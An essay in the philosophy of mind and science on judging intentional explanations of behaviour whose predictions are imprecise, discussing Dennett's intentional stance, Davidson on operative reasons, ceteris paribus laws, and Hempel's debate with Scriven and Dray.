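# How intentional explanations of behaviour are judged when their predictions are imprecise

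## What an intentional explanation says and what it predicts

An intentional explanation explains an act by the beliefs, desires and reasons of whoever did it. For example, a woman left a party early because she wanted to catch the last train and thought the walk to the station would take half an hour. People explain one another this way every day without any training, which is why philosophers also call the practice folk psychology. "Intentional" here comes from "intentionality", the term philosophers after Franz Brentano use for the way a belief or a hope is about something. It therefore covers all states that are about something, not only what a person does on purpose.

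An intentional explanation usually has the form "she wanted X, believed that doing A would bring X about, and so did A". The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave this form its best-known modern treatment in a 1963 paper. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains that what Davidson called a primary reason consists of a belief and a "pro-attitude", meaning any state of being in favour of acts of some kind, from a passing urge to a sense of duty. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch because he wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. He also unknowingly warns a burglar that someone is at home. The want and the belief explain why he turned on the light, but they give him no reason for warning the burglar, even though he did both with the same finger movement.

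A causal mechanism consists of the parts and processes that produced the behaviour, described without mentioning beliefs or desires. For the man at the switch, signals travel from his motor cortex down his spinal cord, muscles in his forearm contract, a finger presses on the lever and the contacts close. A detailed enough account would specify which finger presses, how hard and at what instant. An observer who knew only what the man wanted and believed could predict that he would flip the switch soon after coming in, but not which finger he would use.

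The two accounts need not compete. Davidson held that a primary reason causes the act it explains, so on his view citing the reason gives a causal explanation without the anatomy. A physiological account can also hide what different acts have in common. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. He doubts that a physiological view would show anything that unites these episodes and sets them apart from quite different kinds of behaviour. An observer who sees that the animal is after food can group them at once.

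### Three ways to predict a system

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, approached intentional explanations through the predictions they make possible. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a person, animal or machine will do next.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For example, they might predict that a branch will break under the weight of snow. The method should work for anything in principle, but a complicated object has so many variables that it soon becomes unworkable.

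A predictor who takes the *design stance* ignores the object's physics and assumes that it has a certain design and will do what its designers built it to do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works. If somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, the predictor has to go back to the physics.

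The *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor begins by assuming that the system draws the conclusions that matter from its beliefs and acts on them. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downward when the behaviour requires it. The predictor then assigns the beliefs the system ought to have, which are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a separate explanation, such as a lie from someone the system had reason to trust. The predictor also assigns the desires the system ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and include whatever they take to be the best means to those ends. Finally, the predictor works out which act would best serve these desires if the beliefs were true, and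 predicts that act. Dennett says that this last step will yield a decision in many instances but not in all, and much of the difficulty about imprecision arises from that qualification.

In a simple case, a mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. If we assume that the mouse is rational, believes the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and wants to eat and stay out of danger, we can predict that it will go right without a theory of mouse brains. Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, people first revise the beliefs or goals (he must not have heard, she must want something else) and question the system's rationality only later. This habit is sensible, but a person who may always adjust the beliefs afterwards can make an intentional explanation fit whatever happened, so a fair test requires the prediction to be recorded before the act.

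The intentional stance would also be worthless if it suited every object equally well. Dennett considers a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description adds no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was and chose the belief and desire to match. The stance often adds a great deal of predictive power when applied to people, animals and computers, and in many cases there is no other practical way to predict what they will do.

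Using the procedure requires no claim about the system's internal workings. The philosopher Stephen Stich, a critic of the theory, illustrates this with one of Dennett's own examples. Stich's version, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), involves a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as one likes. Sally responds to every input as Ruth does but computes the response quite differently, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Anyone who ascribes Mary's beliefs and desires to all three will predict their actions equally well. An intentional description can therefore be completely successful at predicting actions and still leave open which of two very different mechanisms produces them.

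### The chess computer

Dennett's favourite illustration is a chess-playing computer, which is useful because we can count the outcomes. Suppose it is the computer's turn and the rules allow it 30 moves.

The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance by treating it as an agent that wants to win, knows the rules and can see where the pieces stand. She ranks the 30 available moves by how well they would help it win, and predicts that it will play one from the top of the list. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, which applies Dennett's theory to machine learning, Zerilli assumes 20 or 30 available moves and expects the computer to choose perhaps any of the best four. Dennett had suggested that perhaps half a dozen moves would have any merit. Both figures are rough illustrations, and the true number varies with the position. When a reply is plainly forced, the opponent can predict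 a single move, but in a quiet opening she might have to allow eight or ten.

Someone with a copy of the program could in principle predict more precisely from the design stance, by following its instructions from the present position to the one move the computer will make, provided the machine doesn't break down. A physicist could reach the same move by tracing the electrical energies through the circuits. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", but says it would work, since in a digital machine any quantum-level uncertainties would cancel out unless its builders had installed a device to amplify them. He already thought in 1971 that the best programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. A competent player can name four moves in a minute, but hardly anybody could ever work out by hand the exact move the computer will make.

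### Precision and accuracy

"She predicted it well" can mean that her prediction was precise or that it was accurate. A prediction is more *precise* when it allows fewer of the possible outcomes. In the chess case, the opponent who names four moves out of 30 rules out 26, while the man who traces the program rules out 29. *Accuracy* is how often the outcome is one that the prediction allowed. If the computer plays one of the four moves she named in 88 positions out of 100, her accuracy is 88 per cent.

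The table gives invented figures for several predictors who face the same 100 positions, each with 30 legal moves.

| Prediction | Moves allowed, out of 30 | Correct, out of 100 positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will make some legal move | 30 | 100 |
| It will play one of the ten best | 10 | 97 |
| It will play one of the four best | 4 | 88 |
| It will play the best move | 1 | 55 |
| It will play the move found by tracing an outdated copy of the program | 1 | 40 |
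| It will play the move found by tracing the actual program | 1 | 100 |

An opponent who cuts her list from ten moves to four, and then to one, gains precision at each cut but loses accuracy. Lengthening the list does the reverse, until at 30 moves she is always right but has predicted nothing. Dennett similarly complains that some astrologers' prophecies are so vague that almost any event can seem to confirm them. A mechanistic prediction based on the wrong mechanism, such as the outdated program, can be as precise as possible and still be wrong more often than not.

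Precision and accuracy can increase together, as the last row of the table shows, and better knowledge can improve both within the intentional stance too. Dennett imagines that the computer might have information about its opponent's weakness for exchanges of knights and bishops. If the opponent learns that the computer has this information, she can rank such exchanges higher, and may then be able to name two moves and be right more often than she was with four. She cannot become more accurate merely by shortening her list while her knowledge stays the same. Forecasters can combine precision and accuracy into a single score, and the choice of scoring method affects who ranks highest.

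Outside games, a predictor has no fixed list of outcomes to choose from, so she has to decide how finely to describe the act. The intentional stance is, in Dennett's words, "notoriously unable to predict the exact purchase and sell decisions of stock traders", and it can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech either. But an observer can be very confident about slightly less specific predictions, such as that a given trader will stay out of utility shares today, or that the politician will break with his party and back the unions. Dennett counts this neutrality about detail as a strength because it lets a predictor chain one forecast to the next without working out every intermediate motion. He also argues that the coarse patterns these forecasts rely on are real features of the world.

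### The reason given and the reason acted on

In the chess example, an observer supplies the beliefs and desires. Very often the agent supplies them when asked why they acted, which makes a different kind of error possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that favour or justify an act, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it, from reasons that the agent took to favour it and that guided her. Reasons of the second kind can explain an act without justifying it at all. Another entry in the encyclopedia gives the example of Galahad, a man engaged in a pointless activity that he mistakes for an effective means to indefensible ends.

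The *operative reason* is the reason the agent acted on, as opposed to one that would merely have justified the act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, a person may have many reasons for doing what she did and yet have acted on only one of them. Davidson thought that only a causal connection could account for the difference. A manager might turn down a job applicant who lacks experience and whose accent she dislikes. If she rejected him because of his accent, that was the operative reason, even if his lack of experience would have justified the decision.

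A *stated reason* is the reason an agent or system gives when asked, or writes out before answering. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason matches what actually determined the behaviour. If the manager cites the lack of experience, her stated reason has low faithfulness whether she is lying or sincerely believes it. Zerilli uses the word in much the same way for machines, calling an explanation of an automated decision faithful if it matches how the system computed the decision.

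An explanation can predict behaviour correctly without being faithful. Suppose that a knight move both wins a pawn and protects the king. One observer predicts the move because the computer wants to win pawns, and another because it puts its king's safety first. When the computer plays the move, both predictions are correct and equally precise, but one or both observers may be wrong about what made the difference in the program. Only a position in which the two aims call for different moves could begin to show which explanation, if either, is faithful. The same would hold if the computer printed its own reason for the move.

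This raises two questions. The first is whether imprecision makes an intentional explanation a poor one. The opponent who can only narrow 30 moves to four may have explained less well than the man with the trace, or she may have explained something else, at a level of detail that suits her purpose. The second is whether tolerance for imprecision, if justified, also justifies trust in stated reasons. Zerilli defends roughly this step when he argues that if intentional explanations are good enough for assessing human decisions, they should, other things being equal, be good enough for assessing automated ones. But a person can accept four candidate moves and still want to know whether the stated reason was the one behind the decision. The manager's excuse about experience may predict most of her rejections, but the applicant with the accent would still have a grievance.

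## Why predictions drawn from reasons stay imprecise

The chess computer's opponent knew the machine's goal and could see every legal move. People who predict other people rarely have so much information. Suppose that Nadia has run out of milk, wants some for breakfast tomorrow, and believes that the corner shop sells it until ten. Her flatmate knows all this at seven in the evening and predicts that she will go to the shop. He will probably be right, but her want and her belief don't imply that she will go, so his prediction depends on several further assumptions.

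### From a want to an act

Nadia could also satisfy the same desire by borrowing milk from a neighbour, ordering it on her phone, or getting up early to buy it before breakfast. Philosophers often deal with this by building a ranking into the generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives a version in which a person who wants something and believes an act to be an optimal means of getting it will attempt that act. This picks out a single act only if the person has compared the means and found one of them best. Nadia may have no view on whether the shop is better than the neighbour, in which case her flatmate could know all her reasons and still be unable to say which she will choose.

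She also wants to see the end of a film and to stay out of the rain. Her flatmate may know about these desires without knowing how strong they are, but whether she goes out now depends on whether she wants the milk more than the film. The strength of her desires may also change during the evening, for instance if the film turns out to be dull.

Nadia's belief about the shop will lead her to go out only if she also believes that it is not yet ten, that she has money, and that nobody else has bought milk on the way home. Davidson says in *Mental Events* that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only as further beliefs, desires and attitudes modify them, "without limit". His example is an attempt to define a belief by behaviour alone. If a man answers "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, his answer shows that he believes it only if he understands English and meant the sound as a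 reply. Each repair to the definition adds another mental condition. The flatmate faces the same problem and deals with it by assuming that the rest of Nadia's beliefs are unremarkable.

A prediction can also go wrong because someone knows one thing under two names. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, discuss Oedipus, who wished not to marry his mother and believed that he could avoid it. He then married Jocasta without knowing that she was his mother. Philosophers call these Frege cases, after the German logician Gottlob Frege. An observer who knew who Jocasta was, and described Oedipus's wishes only by the people they concerned, would have predicted that he would refuse her. A correct prediction required knowing how Oedipus thought of her. Similarly, Nadia may have sworn never again to buy anything from a man who once overcharged her,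 but still buy from the corner shop because she does not know that he has taken it over.

Finally, "going to the shop" covers many different bodily movements. Nadia's reasons don't settle which foot she sets off on, just as the reasons of the man at the light switch didn't settle which finger he used. This imprecision can't make the flatmate wrong about whether there will be milk, but not knowing how much she wants to see the film could.

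### Davidson on generalisations that stay rough

More information, such as how much Nadia cares about the film, could fill some of these gaps and improve the flatmate's prediction. Davidson argued that such improvement has a limit. His essay "Psychology as Philosophy", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), compares the law for a body falling in a vacuum with the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. Both come with conditions. A physicist can check beforehand whether there is air in the chamber and knows how to allow for it, but we have no comparable way of checking beforehand whether some other desire will override the wish for an omelette. Davidson says that we would need a quantitative calculus that took in all the relevant beliefs and desires to predict the act from reasons, and he sees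 no hope of refining everyday explanation into one.

*Mental Events* distinguishes two ways in which a rough generalisation might become exact. Scientists can sharpen some generalisations while keeping the same vocabulary. A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if someone is hammering on its ends. Physicists can add the force of the hammer to the rule, since force belongs to the same theory as length and temperature. Davidson calls such generalisations *homonomic*. Other generalisations give us reason to think that there is an exact law, but one we could state only in a different vocabulary. He calls these *heteronomic*, and thinks most practical knowledge is like this. We may know from experience that people who haven't slept lose their tempers easily. An exact version, if there is one, would probably mention brain chemistry and leave out tempers.

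He gives two reasons for thinking that predictions from beliefs and desires can't become exact while they are still stated in those terms. One is that too much of what affects the mind is not mental. A burst pipe or a drop in blood sugar may change Nadia's plans, and her flatmate could not have foreseen either by thinking about Nadia's reasons. Physicists, by contrast, can hope to cover everything that acts on the objects they describe.

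The other reason is that we work out a person's beliefs together, by looking for a set of beliefs and desires that makes her behaviour reasonably coherent as a whole. We revise the set as we see more of what she does. We don't consider rationality when we assign a physical property such as weight to an object. Davidson concludes that no exact law can connect mental and physical descriptions, because we assign them by such different standards. The imprecision therefore comes from how we describe the event. He holds that the same event, described in suitable physical terms, is as open to prediction as any other.

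Critics have found gaps in this argument. Suppes, in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, complains that Davidson proves nothing in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* (Davidson's view that mental events are physical but fall under no strict laws when described as mental) objects more specifically that a generalisation might become exact by combining psychological and physical terms. Neither of Davidson's two categories covers this possibility, so he needs a separate argument to rule it out.

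Davidson said that his claim was about what prevents psychologists from eliminating the imprecision, whatever its size. He assumed that meteorology and geology are in practice far less precise than much work on perception. Even if his claim is true, Nadia's flatmate could still predict her behaviour correctly on 99 evenings out of 100.

### Measuring a belief when the desire is unknown

Alexander Rosenberg, an American philosopher of science, argued that we can't use measurement to refine the generalisation that people do what they think will get them what they want. Physicists could improve the laws of heat because they could read thermometers without first assuming the law under test. We have no such instrument for beliefs. We infer what someone believes from what she does by assuming what she wants, and we infer what she wants by assuming what she believes. In both cases we also assume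 the generalisation itself.

Suppose a woman turns down £30 in cash for a ticket that pays £100 if a certain horse wins. We can't tell from her choice alone how likely she thinks the horse is to win, because her choice also depends on how much the money matters to her. If she values money in proportion to the amount, she must think the horse has more than a 30 per cent chance. But if she needs £30 for the train home, so that £30 is worth half as much to her as £100, she must think it has more than a 50 per cent chance.

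An experimenter could try to fix either belief or desire independently of the other. He could offer bets on a fair die, assume that people believe the true odds, and work out what they want from the bets they accept. Or he could assume that people value money in proportion to the amount and work out what they believe. Davidson discusses both methods and thinks neither assumption is justified before there is evidence for it.

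He then describes a cleverer solution by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. A man has two options. The first gives him $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't. The second gives him the kick if it rains and $1,000 if it doesn't. Suppose that he doesn't care which he gets. Let *p* be his degree of belief that it will rain, *a* the value he puts on the money and *b* the value he puts on the kick. Since the options are worth the same to him,

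*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*

which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*) = 0. He does not value the money and the kick equally, so *p* must be one half. This holds however much he wants the money or minds the kick.

The experimenter can now use the rain to measure the man's desires. He sets the value of the kick at 0 and of the $1,000 at 1. If the man is equally happy with $300 for certain and the first option, $300 is worth 0.5 to him. The experimenter can fill in the rest of the scale with further bets, then use it to measure other beliefs. If a bet on a horse with the same two prizes is worth 0.25 to the man, his degree of belief that the horse will win is 0.25.

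Ramsey's method therefore avoids assuming any particular belief or desire, but it does assume that the man's choices follow a consistent pattern and that he has no stake in the rain itself, as a farmer in a drought would. So part of Rosenberg's circle remains, because the experimenter must still assume that people act rationally on what they believe and want. I don't think this is fatal. Physicists have refined many laws about length even though, as Davidson points out, we can't measure length without assuming that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third.

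Ramsey's theory works as a method of prediction only if people are consistent enough in their choices. Davidson spent several years testing versions of it, and ran one experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith. Over a series of sessions, subjects repeatedly chose between every pair in a small set of alternatives. The alternatives were too complicated for subjects to remember their earlier choices, and nobody received a pay-off until the end. Davidson then looked for cases where someone had preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. These inconsistencies gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every subject was almost perfectly consistent. Merely making choices had changed later ones, so a theory that treats preferences as fixed could not have predicted them accurately.

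Davidson also found, unexpectedly, that almost no inconsistencies remained when he combined each person's choices from all the sessions and counted the alternative they had picked more often as the one they really preferred. He took this to show how easily an investigator can read a rational pattern into people's choices. But it could also mean that the subjects had stable preferences all along and that each choice was a noisy measurement of them. If so, repeated measurement did improve the predictions, which Rosenberg thought impossible. Davidson's essay gives neither the number of subjects nor the size of the effect, so we can't tell which reading is right.

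Another way out of the circle would be to measure beliefs without using choices between bets, by asking people what they believe or by watching their non-verbal behaviour. According to Jenson (2015), recent psychological studies show that these two measures often disagree radically, and he takes this as evidence that there may be no such thing as belief. That seems premature to me, since one measure may just be worse than the other. But the disagreement means that an experimenter can't settle what people believe just by asking them.

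On balance, Rosenberg's circle makes beliefs and desires difficult but not impossible to measure, at least for bets in a laboratory. This is little help to Nadia's flatmate, because the shop would close before he could offer her enough bets to compare how much she wants the milk and the film.

### "Other things being equal"

Since nobody can list everything that might interfere, philosophers usually qualify generalisations about reasons with "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). The resulting hedged generalisation allows exceptions without listing them in advance. Rupert (2007), in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology*, considers the generalisation that someone who wants a thing, and believes that a certain act is the most efficient way to get it, will attempt that act. She won't if she thinks the act will have consequences she hates much more, believes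 she can't do it, gets distracted or has a sudden brain haemorrhage, and no one can say precisely where the list of exceptions ends.

*Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) presents the dilemma that the hedge creates, which it takes from the philosopher Marc Lange. Its example is the economic "law" that a product's price rises when demand rises and supply stays the same. Without a hedge this is false, because sellers may not know that demand has risen, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. If we add "so long as nothing interferes", we seem to be saying only that the price will rise unless it doesn't. Likewise, "Nadia goes to the shop whenever she wants milk and thinks the shop has some" is false if she stays in on even one such evening, while "she goes unless something stops her" would be true whatever she did.

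In 1991 Stephen Schiffer and Jerry Fodor debated in the journal *Mind* whether there are true psychological laws of this kind. Schiffer denied that there are. Fischer Servi, in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, describes him as holding that our standards for accepting psychological statements can't support the usual picture of statements as corresponding to facts. Someone who agrees with Schiffer could still explain Nadia's walk by her want and her belief, without claiming that a true law lies behind the explanation.

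Fodor was unwilling to give up commonsense psychology. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote him as saying that its collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". They also report that he thought a scientific psychology would vindicate common sense only if everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires were largely true of the states the science described.

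Part of Fodor's defence is that hedged laws are normal outside fundamental physics. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, illustrates Fodor's view with a geologist who says that, other things being equal, rocks from one stratum will always lie below rocks from another. Fodor would call this a law because it supports claims about what would happen in other circumstances and plays a basic part in geological explanations.

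Fodor also tried to say what makes a hedged law true. Nadia's want and belief alone are not enough to make her go to the shop, but they might be enough together with further conditions that a more basic science could describe, such as facts about her brain. Philosophers call these further conditions a *completer*. The completer may differ from person to person, since the same belief may depend on different physical states in different people. Fodor therefore agrees with Davidson that an exact account of the act would have to go beyond beliefs and desires, but he still calls the rough generalisation a law.

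Defenders of hedged laws must also avoid granting exceptions too easily. Fodor wanted to treat Oedipus as an exception to the laws of psychology, arguing that people normally know the facts that matter to what they are doing. Aydede and Robbins object that if "normally" means "usually", Oedipus is a normal agent, since he presumably knew who people were on nearly every other occasion. And if he counts as abnormal only on the occasions when he did not know, Fodor needs a reason for excluding those occasions other than that they don't fit the law.

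In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a stricter rule, under which a hedged law has real content if every exception to it has an independent explanation. They did not expect anyone to be able to write out the completed law, but whoever asserts it is committed to finding such an explanation each time it fails. The explanation must cite something that actually interfered, and we must be able to identify this by something other than the failure itself, so "Something must have stopped her" would not be enough.

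This rule excludes lazy excuses, but it also allows some absurd laws. One is the claim that, other things being equal, people who eat porridge on Monday telephone their mothers on Tuesday. Whenever a porridge-eater doesn't telephone, we could probably find an independent explanation, such as a broken phone or a mother who is away, so the claim would pass even though porridge has nothing to do with telephone calls. To exclude it, we would also have to require that when people do call, the porridge helped cause the call. Nadia's want and belief could presumably meet this requirement, since she would not have gone to the shop without them.

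Earman and Roberts think that nobody has explained how hedged laws avoid being trivial or how they fit with ordinary scientific testing. They contrast hedged laws with the laws of fundamental physics. When astronomers use Newton's theory to predict the path of a planet, they assume that no forces act on it except gravity. Newton's theory includes the total force on a body, so astronomers can state this apparent hedge exactly, as the condition that the total force equals the gravitational force. Nadia's flatmate has no such total for her motives, so he can't state the condition that he has left none out.

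Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) don't conclude that psychology or economics is unscientific, because in their view the standing of these sciences never depended on having hedged laws. They suggest that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are pointing to some more respectable claim. Others think the hedge has a definite meaning. Lange thinks it has one when the people who use it share a sense of what counts as a disturbance. According to Strevens's *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (2012), the underlying mechanism determines what the hedge excludes, even if nobody knows what the mechanism is. Only Lange's proposal would help someone who has to make a prediction today, since she can use a shared understanding in advance but not a mechanism that nobody has described.

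### A missed appointment

Suppose Daniel has agreed to meet his sister at a café at noon. He wants to see her, and he believes the 11:30 train will get him there on time. She predicts that he will come, but he doesn't. Under Pietroski and Rey's rule, whether his absence counts against the generalisation depends on what she can find out.

If his train was stuck in a tunnel for an hour, the rule is satisfied. The railway company will have a record of the delay, and the delay will also explain why the other passengers were late. If he thought the appointment was on Sunday, his diary may show it, and he may turn up at the café the next day. But then his absence on Saturday was not an exception, because he never had the belief his sister's prediction relied on.

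She might decide instead that he did not really want to come. If her only evidence is that he stayed away, she has just redescribed his absence, and the rule is not satisfied. It would be satisfied if he had told a friend on Friday that he was dreading the lunch. "He forgot" needs similar support, such as evidence that he also missed a phone call that morning, one he had been looking forward to.

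The rule helps her tell a real explanation from an excuse on Saturday afternoon, but she could not have used it on Friday to predict whether he would come. She could have written down beforehand that he would come unless he was ill or the trains were disrupted. That is a real prediction, and the mistake about the day would have proved it wrong if she had taken for granted that he knew the date. Or she could have replaced the hedge with a number. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz interprets a hedged law as a claim that the outcome is highly probable under the stated conditions. If Daniel had kept 19 of their last 20 appointments, she might have put the chance of his coming at 95 per cent. She would not have learned from this what could go wrong, but she could have checked the accuracy of such forecasts by keeping a record of them.

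## Whether a good explanation has to predict

On Friday, Daniel's sister predicted that he would come to their lunch. He didn't, but she could explain his absence once she learned that he had mistaken the day. Everyday explanations by reasons often convince us once we know what the person did, even though nobody predicted it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this is a defect.

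### Hempel's thesis

The philosopher Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is that the event happened. His example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) comes from John Dewey, who lifted glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, and then went back in. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. This explanation combines particular facts, such as the temperature of the suds, with general laws, such as the law that a gas expands when warmed at constant pressure. Anyone who accepts these facts and laws can deduce that the bubbles would grow and then recede.

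Some laws give only the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of John Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcal infection and recovers. Hempel would accept the penicillin as an explanation of Jones's recovery if people who take it are very likely to recover, but not if fewer than half of them do.

Hempel required any acceptable explanation of an event to show that the event "was to be expected", either with certainty or with reasonable probability. He concluded that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, because anyone who had the same information in time could have predicted the event.

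The symmetry thesis holds that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, and that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. Hempel left the second claim open. Doctors can predict a case of measles from small whitish spots inside the patient's cheeks, but we would hesitate to say that the spots explain the fever. We can also work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Being able to predict something is therefore not enough to explain it, and the dispute about explaining behaviour by reasons is over whether it is necessary.

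An explanation by reasons can meet Hempel's condition even if nobody predicted the behaviour. Daniel's mistake about the day meets it, because his sister could have predicted his absence if she had known on Friday that he thought the lunch was on Sunday. "He can be forgetful" does not meet it, because a forgetful man who has kept 19 of his last 20 appointments will probably keep the next one too.

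The condition is harder to meet when several acts would serve the same desire. Suppose Nadia could get milk equally well from the shop, from a neighbour or by ordering it on her phone, and is equally likely to do each. Given her desire and beliefs, the probability that she goes to the shop is only one third. On Hempel's account, they explain why she got milk but not why she went to the shop for it.

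### Unlikely outcomes and hindsight

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought a good explanation could leave the outcome unlikely. His example was paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with syphilis. Few untreated syphilis patients get it, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should predict that the patient won't. But if the patient does develop paresis, Scriven argued, the doctor can explain it by the syphilis, since nothing else causes it.

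Hempel replied that we could then explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstake by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Only ticket holders can win, but nearly all of them lose.

Whether this reply works depends on what we want to explain. Suppose that ten in every 100 untreated syphilis patients develop paresis, and that nobody else does. The infection explains why one patient has paresis when his uninfected brother doesn't, but not why he has it when 90 other patients with syphilis don't. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's theory is that a factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes its probability, and syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to ten per cent. The sweepstake ticket would also help to explain the man's win, which seems less odd if the question is why he won when his brother, who never bought a ticket, didn't.

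Many explanations that cite a person's reasons resemble the paresis case. Suppose that two in 100 employees resign in the month after their manager refuses them a pay rise, compared with one in 1,000 in an ordinary month. A refusal would make resignation 20 times as likely, but anyone who predicted that an employee would resign after a refusal would still be wrong 98 times out of 100.

Hempel suggested that explanations that don't allow prediction leave out a relevant fact. Intense ultraviolet radiation causes some skin cancers, although very often it does not lead to cancer. When it does, he suggested, the full explanation includes the patient's sensitivity to radiation. If the only test for sensitivity is whether someone develops cancer after intense exposure, a doctor could not have known beforehand that the patient was sensitive. But if she had known, she could have predicted the cancer.

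Hempel said the same about another of Scriven's cases, in which a man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. People could have known before the murder that he was jealous, but only the murder showed that he was jealous enough to kill. Hempel called an explanation *self-evidencing* if the event it explains is an indispensable part of the evidence for it. He denied that such explanations are circular, because someone who asks why the man killed his wife already knows that he did and does not need it proved.

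Hempel is right about circularity, but the evidence for a self-evidencing explanation can still be weak. He gives the example of explaining dark lines in a star's spectrum by hydrogen in its atmosphere. Astronomers may have no other evidence of the hydrogen, but if their theory implies that the lines appear only when hydrogen is present, the lines are very strong evidence. We have no comparable theory of how jealous a man must be before he kills, so we could say of any jealous man that he was jealous enough if he killed and not jealous enough if he didn't.

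Scriven also objected that people can explain events without knowing any law. A man who knocks a desk with his knee can explain why the inkwell on it tipped over. Hempel answered that anyone who says the knock caused the spill tacitly claims that some law connects the two. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who give or accept the explanation have no idea what the law is, so it is hard to see how the law could help them understand the spill. Nadia's flatmate likewise understands her trip to the shop without knowing any exact law about wants and beliefs.

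### Dray's appropriate acts

The Canadian philosopher William Dray thought that explanations by reasons have a different aim, which is to show that an action was the thing to have done for those reasons. Suppose a historian finds that a general who withdrew across a river believed the enemy had twice as many men, and that he wanted to save his army. For Dray, these reasons can explain the withdrawal even if the general was wrong about the enemy's numbers, as long as withdrawing would have been right if he had been correct. The historian relies on a judgement about what is appropriate in such a situation, which Dray called a principle of action, and doesn't need a law about what generals usually do.

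Hempel objected that often no single act is the thing to do. In his example, you may draw one metal ball from either of two urns and keep it. One urn contains platinum and lead balls and the other contains gold and silver balls, in unknown proportions. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead in the ratio 1000:100:10:1. If you are cautious, you will compare the worst outcomes and choose the gold and silver urn, since you are sure of at least a silver ball. If you are optimistic, you will compare the best outcomes and choose the urn with platinum in it. Decision theorists have proposed both rules, and several others, without agreeing on which is rational. A principle of action can't explain why somebody chose one urn if choosing the other would have been just as reasonable.

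His main objection applies even when only one act is appropriate. The general's beliefs and aims may show that it would have been rational for him to withdraw, but they give us no grounds for believing that he did withdraw, because generals sometimes stand and fight when they shouldn't. To explain what happened, we have to add that this general was disposed to do what was rational. Hempel's repaired version, applied to the general, goes like this:

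- The general was in a situation of type C.
- He was a rational agent.
- In a situation of type C, any rational agent will withdraw.
- Therefore, the general withdrew.

The third line describes what rational agents do, whereas Dray's principle concerned what they ought to do. The line is therefore a general law of the kind Dray thought historians did not need.

Hempel also points out that a critic of the historian would ask whether the general was inclined to see withdrawing as the thing to do, not whether it really was. The general may have had an excellent reason to withdraw but done so only because he misread an order, which is Davidson's point about operative reasons. Dray's standard can't distinguish this case from one in which he withdrew for the excellent reason, since withdrawing was equally appropriate in both.

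Hempel argues that evidence can show the second line, that the agent was rational, to be false, even though we assume rationality when we work out what people want. We sometimes keep our view of a person's beliefs and aims and conclude that he acted irrationally. The general may have overlooked something he knew, lost sight of part of what he wanted or made a mistake in his reasoning, and each of these is more likely if he was tired or in a hurry. Hempel suggests that we might treat the rational agent as physicists treat the ideal gas, which no real gas matches exactly although many come close.

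Hempel seems to be right here, since a reason can justify an act without having influenced it. But a historian would find his third line very hard to supply. Nobody can describe a situation so fully that every rational general in it would withdraw, and a line that held only "other things being equal" would have all the problems of hedged generalisations. In practice, she could claim at most that a general with these beliefs and aims would probably have withdrawn.

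### Predicting a pattern

Sigmund Freud once found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes in September. He had few patients at the time, and one had written that she would arrive on 20 October. He explained the slip as a wish that the date had already come. Hempel grants for the sake of argument that strong wishes shape slips of the pen. Even so, Freud could have inferred only that some slip would express the wish, not that he would write that date in that place. Hempel calls this a *partial explanation* because it explains why the event belonged to a wide class but not why it took its particular form.

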